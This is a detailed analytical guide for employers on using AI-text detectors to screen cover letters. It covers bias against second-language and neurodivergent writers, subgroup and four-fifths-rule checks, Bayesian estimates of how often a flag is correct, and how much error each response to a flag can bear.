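ETS, which runs the TOEFL, has studied essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Jiang, a research scientist there, describes detectors that identified ChatGPT's GRE essays with close to 100% accuracy. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) cites this research as showing, on a large dataset, that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao helped write the studies, so this assessment isn't independent. ETS could also build its detectors from real answers to known questions, which few employers can do. Hao warns that other detectors may have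 unequal error rates for second-language writers, demographic groups and people with unusual writing styles.

The evidence closest to hiring is more reassuring. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test. This rules out a gap close to the size of the 2023 one, but there could still be a smaller gap. Only 1,580 applicants across all six years reported a language-test score. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, the overall false-positive rate of 0.8% would produce about six false flags in that half, so the study could easily have missed a rate twice as high as other applicants'.

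Natarajan and colleagues found the opposite difference from Liang's in their talent programme. Essays from 2022 by citizens of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States had the highest average AI score, 0.21. Averages were 0.20 for the rest of Europe (excluding the former Soviet Union), 0.13 for East and Southeast Asia, 0.09 for sub-Saharan Africa and 0.08 for the Indian subcontinent. They suggest that language models learned mostly from text written in the five English-speaking countries and so write more like people there. But citizenship is a poor guide to language, since many applicants from India or Nigeria will have gone to school in English.

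Scores also differed by gender, averaging 0.09 for men, 0.11 for women and 0.14 for applicants who gave another gender. The differences are statistically significant, but averages don't show how many people a threshold would flag. For example, if 100 people all score 0.10, a threshold of 0.9 flags nobody. If 95 of them score 0.05 and five score 1.0, the average is almost the same, but the threshold flags five.

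### When AI polishing widens the gap

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) compared 72 journal abstracts published no later than 2021. Half were by authors at institutions in the same five English-speaking countries, and half were by authors in countries where English is neither an official nor a majority language. Pratama ran the originals through three web tools, then had ChatGPT and Gemini each improve every abstract's readability and tested those versions with the same tools.

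| Tool | Originals wrongly flagged, native | Originals wrongly flagged, non-native | Polished versions scored 100% AI, native | Polished versions scored 100% AI, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 11% | 25% |
| ZeroGPT | 19% | 14% | 1% | 3% |
| DetectGPT | 28% | 36% | 33% | 35% |

On the unaided abstracts, the gaps for ZeroGPT and DetectGPT are in opposite directions and are only two and three abstracts, so they could easily be chance. GPTZero made no errors on 36 abstracts, but its true error rate could still be about 8%.

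GPTZero's gap on the polished abstracts is more worrying. It scored 18 of the 72 polished versions of non-native abstracts as entirely AI, compared with 8 of the 72 native ones. The average score was also significantly higher for non-native authors, but the statistical test overstated the strength of this result by treating two versions of the same abstract as independent. The gap possibly arose because the models changed more when the original English was weaker. If so, GPTZero measured the rewording correctly, but second-language writers would still be wrongly flagged more often under a rule that allowed polishing. An employer with such a rule would need to check for wrongful flags on polished letters as well as unaided ones.

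### Professionally edited text

Some applicants pay a person to edit their letters. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native speakers before and after a professional editor revised them. The documents came from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works. More than a third were from its service for admissions documents, which makes the collection unusually relevant to applications. The company prohibited AI rewriting but let editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors.

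The table shows how often some freely available detectors flagged the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| MAGE, a trained detector | 21.9% | 8.9% |

The size of these rates means little because Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a 0-to-1 scale and flagged anything above 0.5, whether or not that was a sensible threshold. For average log-probability, their formula flags any text with a perplexity below about 148, assuming natural logarithms. Most ordinary prose falls below that, so this detector unsurprisingly flagged nearly everything. Their formula for Binoculars appears to be reversed, giving a higher AI score to a higher ratio, so its near-zero error rate in the study isn't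 reassuring either.

Comparing scores before and after editing is more useful because the author and content stayed the same. Editing moved the entropy score towards AI, and heavier editing moved it further. Scores from two trained detectors, RADAR and MAGE, moved towards human. Park and colleagues tested no commercial products, so we don't know how editing affects Pangram's or GPTZero's errors.

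In the TOEFL experiment, by contrast, making the English more native-like reduced flags. ChatGPT was told to improve word choice there, which tends to add rarer words, whereas professional editors spend much of their time correcting mistakes, and a mistake is often the least predictable word in a sentence. Second-language writing can therefore score as more or less predictable than first-language writing, depending on whether its plain vocabulary or its errors affect the score more. This may partly explain why the studies disagree.

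### Formal and neurodivergent writers

People often say that detectors penalise formal writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites 2023 reports of the problem with literature reviews mentioned earlier and of false-positive rates of around 8% for some types of medical informatics journal. Karr and colleagues' older abstracts suggest that formality alone doesn't trigger recent trained detectors, but simple predictability scores are still more likely to be wrong about formal writing.

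Claims that autistic writers are wrongly flagged rest mainly on personal accounts. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) describe a professor accused of using AI because of their emails, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a similar accusation. To test the claim, they ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Among about 33,000 of the longer posts, cut to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

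The difference is statistically significant but small, at about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Perplexity and burstiness were no lower in the posts from autism forums, which doesn't support the usual explanation for the difference. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so some flags may have been correct. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from where each person posted, and they tested only one detector, which was trained to recognise GPT-2 and is a poor guide to the tools employers buy now. For writers with ADHD, they cite concerns and experiences but no measured error rates.

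In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. This difference may reflect whom teachers suspect rather than what detectors flag.

### Running a subgroup check

An employer can compare how often each group is wrongly flagged in the pre-ChatGPT applications it uses to set a threshold. It needs to know each applicant's group, ideally from voluntary equality-monitoring forms that recruiters never see. Guessing from names would put many people in the wrong group and could hide a real difference between groups.

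Flags on current applications can't replace this check. In the public-policy programme's 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The older essays showed no such gap, so most of the 2025 gap probably reflects greater AI use among international applicants rather than bias.

The employer runs the detector at its normal threshold and counts the applicants flagged in each group. It can then calculate an approximate 95% interval for the difference:

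(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the false-positive rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Suppose the detector flags 12 of 300 second-language applicants (4%) and 6 of 600 first-language applicants (1%). The difference is 3 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.4. The employer can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but not of its size.

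If second-language applicants wrote shorter letters, length might explain part of the gap. Comparing letters of similar length would show whether a higher minimum word count could reduce it. The gap would still be unfair to those applicants, whatever its cause.

The next table gives the approximate number of applicants needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level.

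| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 3% | 760 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A large employer can detect a tenfold gap between groups in the rate of wrongful flags, but hardly anyone has enough old applications to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. With small groups, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the rates are similar. If the detector flags none of 50 disabled applicants, the true rate for disabled applicants could still be about 6%.

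An employer with few old letters can learn more by looking at scores below the threshold. Suppose second-language applicants wrote 10% of the letters but 30% of those in the top-scoring tenth. That gap would be a warning sign even if the detector flagged nobody, though it wouldn't prove that these applicants would exceed the threshold more often. An employer who compares 20 unrelated groups should expect about one "significant" gap by chance, so it helps to choose the groups before looking at the results.

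### What the four-fifths rule misses

American employers often check selection methods with the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares pass rates across race, sex and ethnic groups:

ratio = a group's pass rate ÷ the highest pass rate of any group

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a method disadvantages one group, even if unintentionally.

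Suppose every applicant is honest, and an employer rejects everyone its detector flags. If the detector flags 10% of one group and 1% of another, the pass rates are 90% and 99%. Their ratio is 90 ÷ 99, or about 0.91, which satisfies the rule even though the first group is ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. If the second group's flag rate stayed at 1%, the first group's would have to exceed 20.8% before the ratio fell below 0.8. The rule is insensitive here because it compares pass rates, which are high for both groups, instead of wrongful rejection rates.

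A screen can also fail the rule when its errors are evenly spread across groups. If an employer had rejected everyone with a flagged essay in the public-policy programme's 2025 cycle, 30.7% of international applicants and 61.4% of domestic ones would have passed, a ratio of 0.50. The rule doesn't compare international and domestic applicants, but the arithmetic would be the same for two ethnic groups that used AI at different rates. An employer therefore needs the false-positive rate for each group as well as the ratio.

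The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement, and meeting it has never guaranteed legal protection. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. If 100 of 1,000 honest applicants in one group were flagged, compared with 10 of 1,000 in another, the difference would easily be statistically significant.

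The rule has had less practical force since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on unintended discrimination. Applicants can still sue over adverse impact under the Civil Rights Act, which the order couldn't repeal, and some states have similar laws. Agencies can revise or withdraw the guidelines without Congress, so an employer should check their current status before relying on the 0.8 figure.

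## Working out how likely a flagged applicant is to have used AI

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. For a fixed threshold and one kind of text, this rate is the same whether 1% or 90% of applicants used AI. But when fewer applicants use AI (a lower base rate), a larger share of the flags are wrong, and if nobody used AI, every flag is wrong even if the false-positive rate is low.

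### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 50 of them (5%) send AI-written text. The detector catches 66% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, as GPTZero did in the talent programme's test above. It flags 33 of the 50 AI users and 19 of the 950 people who wrote their own applications. Of the 52 flagged applicants, 33 used AI, so the positive predictive value is 63%.

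The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. The highest, 56%, comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* and is the share of applicants in the 2025 cycle with at least one flagged essay.

| Base rate | AI users flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged applicants who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 19.8 | 25% | 0.3% |
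| 5% | 33 | 19 | 63% | 2% |
| 20% | 132 | 16 | 89% | 8% |
| 56% | 370 | 9 | 98% | 31% |

As a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all applicants who used AI and were flagged. The denominator adds the share who did not use AI but were flagged. If 5% of applicants use AI, the probability that a flagged applicant used it is 0.033 ÷ (0.033 + 0.019), or 63% again.

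Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it classifies most text correctly. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a hypothetical detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human essays. If 1% of a class's essays are AI-generated, only 16% of the detector's flags are correct, compared with 95% if half the essays are AI-generated.

The same rule is easier to do in your head with odds:

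odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

Statisticians call the last part the likelihood ratio. For the detector in the table, it is 66 ÷ 2, or 33. At a 1% base rate, the odds that an applicant used AI start at 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 33, giving 33 to 99, or 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance.

### A much better detector, and a group it fails

The next table compares that detector with two others. The first has the rates that *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports for Gemini 4 Carbon, which caught 97% of fully AI-generated text and flagged 0.01% of human documents. The second combines a 66% detection rate with the 61% false-positive rate that seven detectors averaged on second-language writers' essays in 2023.

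| Base rate | 66% detection, 2% false positives | 97% detection, 0.01% false positives | 66% detection, 61% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 63% | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.96% | 21% |
| 56% | 98% | 99.99% | 58% |

Nearly every flag from the best detector is correct, even when only one applicant in 100 used AI. The common warning that most flags are wrong when AI use is rare applies to weaker detectors.

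The 0.01% false-positive rate is weak evidence because it rests on a single error in 9,687 documents. The true rate on such documents could be about 0.06%, in which case 94% of flags would still be correct if 1% of applicants used AI. But those documents were mostly essays, news, fiction and similar writing. If the detector flagged 1% of human cover letters, only about half its flags would be correct with the same share of applicants using AI. An employer gains more from checking the false-positive rate on its own old letters than from debating how many applicants use AI.

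In the last column, a flag barely changes the chance that an applicant used AI, because its likelihood ratio is 66 ÷ 61, or 1.08. At a 56% base rate, 58% of flagged applicants used AI, compared with 56% of applicants picked at random.

### What changes as more applicants use AI

As AI use rises from 1% to 56% of applicants, the share of flags that are correct rises from 25% to 98%, even though the detector hasn't improved. Each person who writes without AI still has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. The number of wrongful flags falls from about 20 to 9 because fewer people write without AI.

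Those nine people may be worse off than the 20 were, because an employer may find their honest denials harder to believe. At a 56% base rate, AI users outnumber them among flagged applicants by about 42 to one, so an employer who asks flagged applicants about their letters will hear many admissions.

A clean result also becomes less reassuring. At a 56% base rate, 31% of unflagged applicants used AI:

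share of unflagged applicants who used AI = base rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ [base rate × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

With a 97% detection rate, about 4% of unflagged applicants would have used AI. But in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 80% of one new model's rewrites while flagging only 0.02% of human abstracts. If 56% of applicants used that model, over 99% of flags would be correct. However, half the unflagged applicants would also have used AI, so the employer would learn very little from a pass.

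### Why the score matters as well as the flag

Positive predictive value is an average over everyone the detector flags, from borderline cases to extreme ones. In the invented threshold table above, a threshold of 0.80 caught 66% of the letters written with AI and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. When the flagged letters are split by score, the share written with AI differs greatly between the groups.

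| Score | Share of AI letters | Share of human letters | Chance of AI at a 5% base rate | Chance of AI at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 11% | 1% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 25% | 0.8% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.95 or more | 30% | 0.2% | 89% | 97% |

If 5% of letters are written with AI, a letter that scores just over the threshold is more likely to have been written by a person than with AI, even though 63% of all flags are correct.

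In principle, Bayes' rule could use the exact text instead of a score band. Schnell writes the chance that text x came from AI as

Pr(AI | x) = b × P_A(x) ÷ [b × P_A(x) + (1 − b) × P_H(x)]

Here b is the base rate, P_A(x) is the probability that an AI writer would produce the text x, and P_H(x) is the probability that a person would. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real letter. The formula uses both P_A and P_H, but perplexity is only a rough estimate of P_A and leaves out P_H.

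Suppose 40% of AI letters and 32% of human letters end with "I look forward to hearing from you". A scoring model would rate the sentence as very predictable, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. At a 20% base rate, seeing the sentence raises the chance that the letter is AI-written to 24%. The chance would reach 100% only if P_H were zero, meaning that no person could have written the text, which is never true of an ordinary cover letter.

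### Estimating the base rate from the flags

An employer doesn't see the base rate, but it does see how many applications the detector flags. That flag rate mixes correct and wrong flags:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the detector flags 30% of all applications, and it catches 66% of those written with AI and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The base rate is then (0.30 − 0.02) ÷ (0.66 − 0.02), so about 44% of applications were written with AI. With that base rate, Bayes' rule gives about a 96% chance that a flagged application was written with AI.

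The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which is usually the number the employer knows least about.

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated base rate when 30% of applications are flagged |
|---|---|
| 97% | 29% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 40% | 74% |
| 30% | 100% |

If the detector flags 30% of applications, a detection rate below 30% would put the estimated share of applicants who used AI above 100%, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. The false-positive rate matters much less here, since raising it from zero to 5% lowers the estimate only from 45% to 41%. It matters a great deal when the detector flags few applications. With 3% flagged, a false-positive rate of 2% implies that 1.6% of applicants used AI, and a rate of 3% implies that none did.

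Even specialists can be unsure how much AI text a detector catches. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used an open version of Pangram to estimate how many web pages contain AI text. The detector caught 90% of fully AI-generated English text when the test included material similar to its training data, and 73% without that material. Using the higher figure would have understated AI use by roughly 20%. The paper therefore varied the detection rate in its calculation and estimated that 22.9% to 24.4% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. An employer can do a simpler version by trying several plausible detection rates.

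Two limits don't require a detection rate at all. Setting it to 100% gives the lowest possible base rate. And since honest applicants can't make up more than the whole pool,

highest possible share of flags that are wrong = false-positive rate ÷ flag rate

If a detector flags 30% of applicants and has a 2% false-positive rate, at most 7% of its flags are wrong. In the public-policy programme, GPTZero's strict label flagged 56.1% of applicants in 2025, compared with an average of 0.8% before ChatGPT. If the earlier error rate still applied, at most 1.4% of the 2025 flags were wrong. The looser rule, which also counted "mixed" labels at any confidence, flagged 75.6% of applicants in 2025 and about 6% in the early years. On the same assumption, at most 8% of its 2025 flags were wrong, and at least 74% of applicants had sent something containing AI wording.

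The medical-school essays leave more doubt. GPTZero flagged 2.7% of essays before ChatGPT and 12.3% in 2023–24, so up to 22% of the later flags could be wrong. Spies and colleagues also tested 104 unedited essays by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all of which scored as AI. If every applicant who used AI had sent an essay like those, the base rate of AI use would be about 10%. If applicants' edits had caused GPTZero to miss half of the AI essays, it would be about 20%.

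The residency applications in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* can't support any estimate. The detector flagged 65.2% of personal statements from before ChatGPT's release and a smaller share afterward, so the formula gives a negative number of AI users for any detection rate above 65.2%.

### Why a detection rate for generated text won't do for edited text

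An employer who takes a detection rate from a test on fully generated text will underestimate AI use if many applicants only had a model reword their drafts. Among Karr and colleagues' older abstracts, Pangram caught 97% of those a model wrote from scratch and 64% of those a model reworded, with no false positives.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants send generated letters, 300 send reworded ones and 600 write unaided. At those rates, Pangram flags 97 generated letters and 192 reworded ones, or 28.9% of the pool. Dividing by 97% gives an estimated base rate of 30%, although the true rate is 40%. The correct detection rate for this pool is about 72%, but the employer can't calculate that without knowing the mix of generated and reworded letters, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

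The predictive value also depends on the employer's rule on AI use. All 289 flags are correct if the employer forbids rewording, but if it allows rewording, 192 of them fall on people who followed the rule, and the predictive value drops to 34%. That is lower than the 2% detector's predictive value at a 5% base rate, even though Pangram flagged nobody who wrote unaided.

Two detectors that catch nearly the same share of AI-generated texts can differ widely on texts that people wrote with a model's help. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the open version of Pangram caught 72.0% of one collection of AI-generated English texts and Binoculars caught 72.7%. On texts written by people and a model together, Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. An employer who saw only the first pair of results would have little reason to prefer either detector.

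A detector's rates may also not hold for another subject. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs. With the threshold reset to allow 0.1% false positives, Pangram detected 66% of the AI-written passages. Its makers report an accuracy above 99% on other material. Proofs are an extreme case because they contain so much notation, but a CV made of job titles and dates is also unlike ordinary prose.

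### How many applicants use AI

No independent study measures how often ordinary cover letters contain AI-written text. Existing figures measure different things, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

The only direct measurements of AI use come from Freelancer.com's own writing tool. The figure of 16.8% of cover letters mentioned earlier dates from 2023, and *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that applicants used the tool for 14.0% of applications in its sample. Both figures exclude other AI tools, so they are minimums for that site.

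The Freelancer.com records also show why survey figures tend to be too high for use in Bayes' rule. 64.6% of workers with access to the tool tried it at least once, yet it produced fewer than a fifth of the letters. A survey of whether people have ever used AI in an application measures something like the 64.6%, but an employer judging one letter needs the share of letters written with AI.

Gartner's figures from the opening section imply that about 20% of candidates had used AI to generate text for a cover letter. TechRound reports that in a survey of British graduates by the careers service Prospects, 43% had used AI to edit a CV or cover letter, 35% to write one from scratch and 26% to answer questions on application forms. An employer who forbids only generated text would start from an estimate closer to 35%, and one who forbids any help would need a higher figure. Some respondents may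 have hidden their AI use, which would make these figures too low.

Polls by companies that sell recruitment or job-search services vary more:

- According to TribLive, the recruitment firm Career Group Companies found in 2025 that 65% of candidates used AI somewhere in the application process. Only 20% of those used it to help with a cover letter, or 13% of all candidates.
- Davis (2026), head of content at the recruiter Reed, cites a poll by the software company Kahoot! in which 65% of graduates were using tools like ChatGPT to write cover letters and job applications.
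- Fortune quotes an industry report that three in four American job seekers use AI to polish their applications.
- In Novoresume's *New Study*, 42% of 2,000 American adults said they had used AI on their last résumé. Novoresume sells a résumé builder.
- *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026), a press release about a Gdoc.io survey of 500 Americans, counts any use in finding work, including research on jobs.

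The first two polls both reported 65%, but their figures for cover letters differ by a factor of up to five. Novoresume asked the most useful question, because "your last résumé" refers to one document instead of every application a person has made. Its figure of 42% still looks high, because the Pew Research Center found that 51% of American adults don't use AI chatbots at all, according to The Next Web (2026). If 42% of adults had used AI on their last résumé, that would be about 86% of all chatbot users. The two surveys may conflict less than this suggests, since Novoresume surveyed only people aged 18 to 64 and some may have used AI features built into other software.

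It seems reasonable to start by assuming that between 13% and 35% of cover letters are AI-generated, though there is a good chance that the share at a particular employer falls outside that range. Within it, between 83% and 95% of flags would be correct for the detector that catches 66% of generated letters and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The false-positive rate is again the more important unknown. If 20% of letters are generated, raising that rate from 2% to 10% cuts the share of correct flags from 89% to 62%.

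University admissions figures are a poor substitute. The 56% figure includes every applicant with at least one flagged essay out of five or more, so it is too high a starting point for judging a single letter.

### When two detectors agree

Suppose a second detector also flags 66% of AI users and 2% of honest applicants, and the employer runs it on the 52 applicants the first detector flagged when 5% of applicants used AI. If its results are independent of the first detector's, each flag multiplies the odds that an applicant used AI by 33. The second detector flags about 22 of the 33 AI users and 0.4 of the 19 honest applicants, so about 98% of the applicants flagged by both detectors used AI, compared with 63% of those flagged by the first.

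If the second detector flags the same 52 applicants, the chance that a flagged applicant used AI stays at 63%. If it flags 26 of the AI users and half of the honest applicants among those 52, the chance rises to 73%. Two detectors that look for the same features are likely to give a chance between 63% and 73%.

Two detectors are independent here if, among texts of the same origin, a flag from one doesn't make a flag from the other more likely. Two good detectors will often agree even if their errors are unrelated, because both tend to flag AI text and pass human text. Karr and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.74 between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores, but they pooled original abstracts with AI versions, so the correlations don't show how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. Desai and colleagues report that the strongest general models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of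 recent news articles, but some of that agreement could be shared error, because nobody knew who had written the articles.

The 2023 tests on second-language essays give clearer evidence that detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If the seven detectors' mistakes had been independent, with an average false-positive rate of 61%, all seven would have flagged about three of the 91 essays. They all flagged 18, probably because plain vocabulary triggered false positives in all of them.

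Adding up several scores from one scoring model is even less informative. Park and colleagues tested four scores, based on word ranks, log-probability, entropy and the GLTR method. At the settings they used, each score flagged at least 99.8% of the unedited human documents written before ChatGPT, so all four would have flagged almost every honest writer.

Agreement between detectors can be stronger evidence when they work on different principles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared the open version of Pangram, a trained detector, with Binoculars, which relies on predictability. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, they had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes on human text were unrelated. Agreement between them was therefore strong evidence of AI use. This is less certain to hold for letters, because many of the trained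 detector's mistakes seem to have come from website templates.

The detectors' misses on AI text overlapped somewhat, and those of two products from the same company overlapped far more. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A pass from both products would therefore reassure an employer less than two independent passes would.

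A recruiter's opinion also can't always be treated as independent of the detector's result. Someone who reads a letter after seeing the flag will probably find signs of AI in it more easily, so the recruiter should give an opinion before seeing the result.

An employer can measure how often both detectors wrongly flag the same letter by running them on its old applications. If each has a 2% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, the expected number of double flags in 1,000 old letters is 0.4. Suppose the employer finds eight, and both detectors flag 55% of its AI-written test letters. It should then treat the pair as a single detector in Bayes' rule, with a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a detection rate of 55%. At a 5% base rate, 78% of double flags would be correct, compared with 98% if the errors were independent.

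## Deciding what to do with a flag

Even when a flag is correct, the employer has to decide what it means for the applicant. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where researchers could identify AI letters from the site's records without relying on a detector.

### What a correct flag tells an employer about ability

On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com released the AI Bid Writer, which reads a job post and drafts a matching letter in one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* covers 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The tool wrote the 16.8% of letters mentioned earlier. Nearly half of the workers used it for under a tenth of their letters, and about a quarter used it for over nine-tenths.

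The researchers measured how closely each letter matched its job post by comparing their words:

word weight = frequency in the text × log[N ÷ (1 + n)]

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words get more weight. The tailoring score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights. It ranges from 0 for no shared vocabulary to 1 for identical proportions. Repeating the employer's terms raises the score, whether or not the applicant understands them.

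The researchers then compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and they estimate that using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 0.38 percentage points from 7.37%, a relative gain of 5.2%. The callback result is fragile because it depends on the two groups otherwise following the same trend, and GPT-4, which came out only a month before the tool, may have affected them differently.

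Letters became much less useful to employers. Before the launch, an applicant whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored had a 17% better chance of getting the job. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers gave more weight to the site's reputation score, whose link with callbacks strengthened by 22%. The researchers found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled and completed.

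Among workers with access to the tool, those who used it had previously written letters about as tailored, and won work about as often, as those who didn't. An employer who knew that a model wrote a letter would therefore have learned very little about the worker's past performance. Workers sent over three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the tool's button, but a few spent five minutes or more, and the better writers tended to spend longer. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%, though workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them. A detector could easily flag a letter however much care the worker took over it.

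A correct flag on an ordinary cover letter is therefore mostly a reason to ignore the letter rather than reject the applicant. A correct flag matters more on a writing sample, because the sample's only purpose is to show how the applicant writes. If the employer banned AI drafting, a correct flag also shows that the applicant broke the rule, though this hardly distinguishes them if half the applicants did the same.

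In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert use coding jobs on the same site to estimate what employers lose when they can't learn anything from letters. Before language models spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in how tailored a letter was as much as a $26 lower bid. Bids ran from $30 to $250. More tailored letters reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

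Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the older market and simulated it with letters that told employers nothing. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. On the real site, the link between letters and callbacks only halved, and wages held steady for at least the first few months. But the model also implies that a worker's visible record, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. If so, employers who turned to reputation scores were favouring established workers over equally able newcomers.

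### The case for screening

The best argument for screening also comes from the Freelancer.com records. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters the tool wrote and by 36% for letters it didn't. Some of the second group probably came from ChatGPT. The rest came from people who tailored their own letters but got less credit for it because others could use AI to produce similar ones. A screen that reliably separated AI-written letters from the rest could help honest writers regain that credit.

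A detector would have to catch most AI letters before an employer could trust that the letters it passes were written by people. Pangram missed most of one new model's rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, so an employer who trusted every letter that passed could favor applicants who used a chatbot the detector misses.

Some employers also use AI models to rank applications, which can work against the screen. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the results from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above average, and those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.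 They most consistently gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advert.

In the worst pairing, the 25 strongest candidates used Llama and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, which pushed about two of the strong candidates out of the top half. Random variation in the scores pushed out about two more. Pagan and colleagues argue that this disadvantages people who can't pay for better models. That seems overstated, since several large companies offer free chatbots and few applicants run a model on their own laptop. The researchers also matched CVs to jobs themselves, so none of these candidates had chosen to apply. Still, an employer who ranks letters with a model that gives higher scores for closeness to the advert is encouraging applicants to use AI, and punishes them for it if it then rejects AI-written letters.

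### How much error each response can bear

The rates in this table are judgements about what is tolerable, and other employers might reasonably choose different ones. The third column uses the earlier rule that finding no flags in n old applications rules out a false-positive rate above about 3 ÷ n.

| Response to a flag | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | Old applications needed, with no flags | Main cost |
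|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection | 0.1% | 3,000 | Honest people lose the job without a hearing |
| Lower mark | 0.5% | 600 | The same loss for anyone near the cut-off, and harder to notice |
| Supervised task for flagged applicants only | 2% | 150 | Extra work and stress for the applicant |
| A question to the applicant | 5% | 60 | Staff time, and some awkwardness |
| Closer reading | 10% | 30 | Staff time |
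| Statistics on the whole pool | Any rate, if known | Enough to measure it | No help with individual applicants |

Few employers have 3,000 old applications for similar jobs, so few could show that automatic rejection was safe even if it was.

Lowering an applicant's mark because of a flag often has the same effect as rejecting them. If 200 people compete for eight interviews, losing one point out of ten will eliminate nearly anyone near the cut-off. Applicants can't contest a deduction they aren't told about. Recruiters may also have already marked the letter down for sounding generic, as the admissions officers in the public-policy study seem to have done with essays they suspected were written with AI. Deducting marks for the flag would then penalise the same wording twice.

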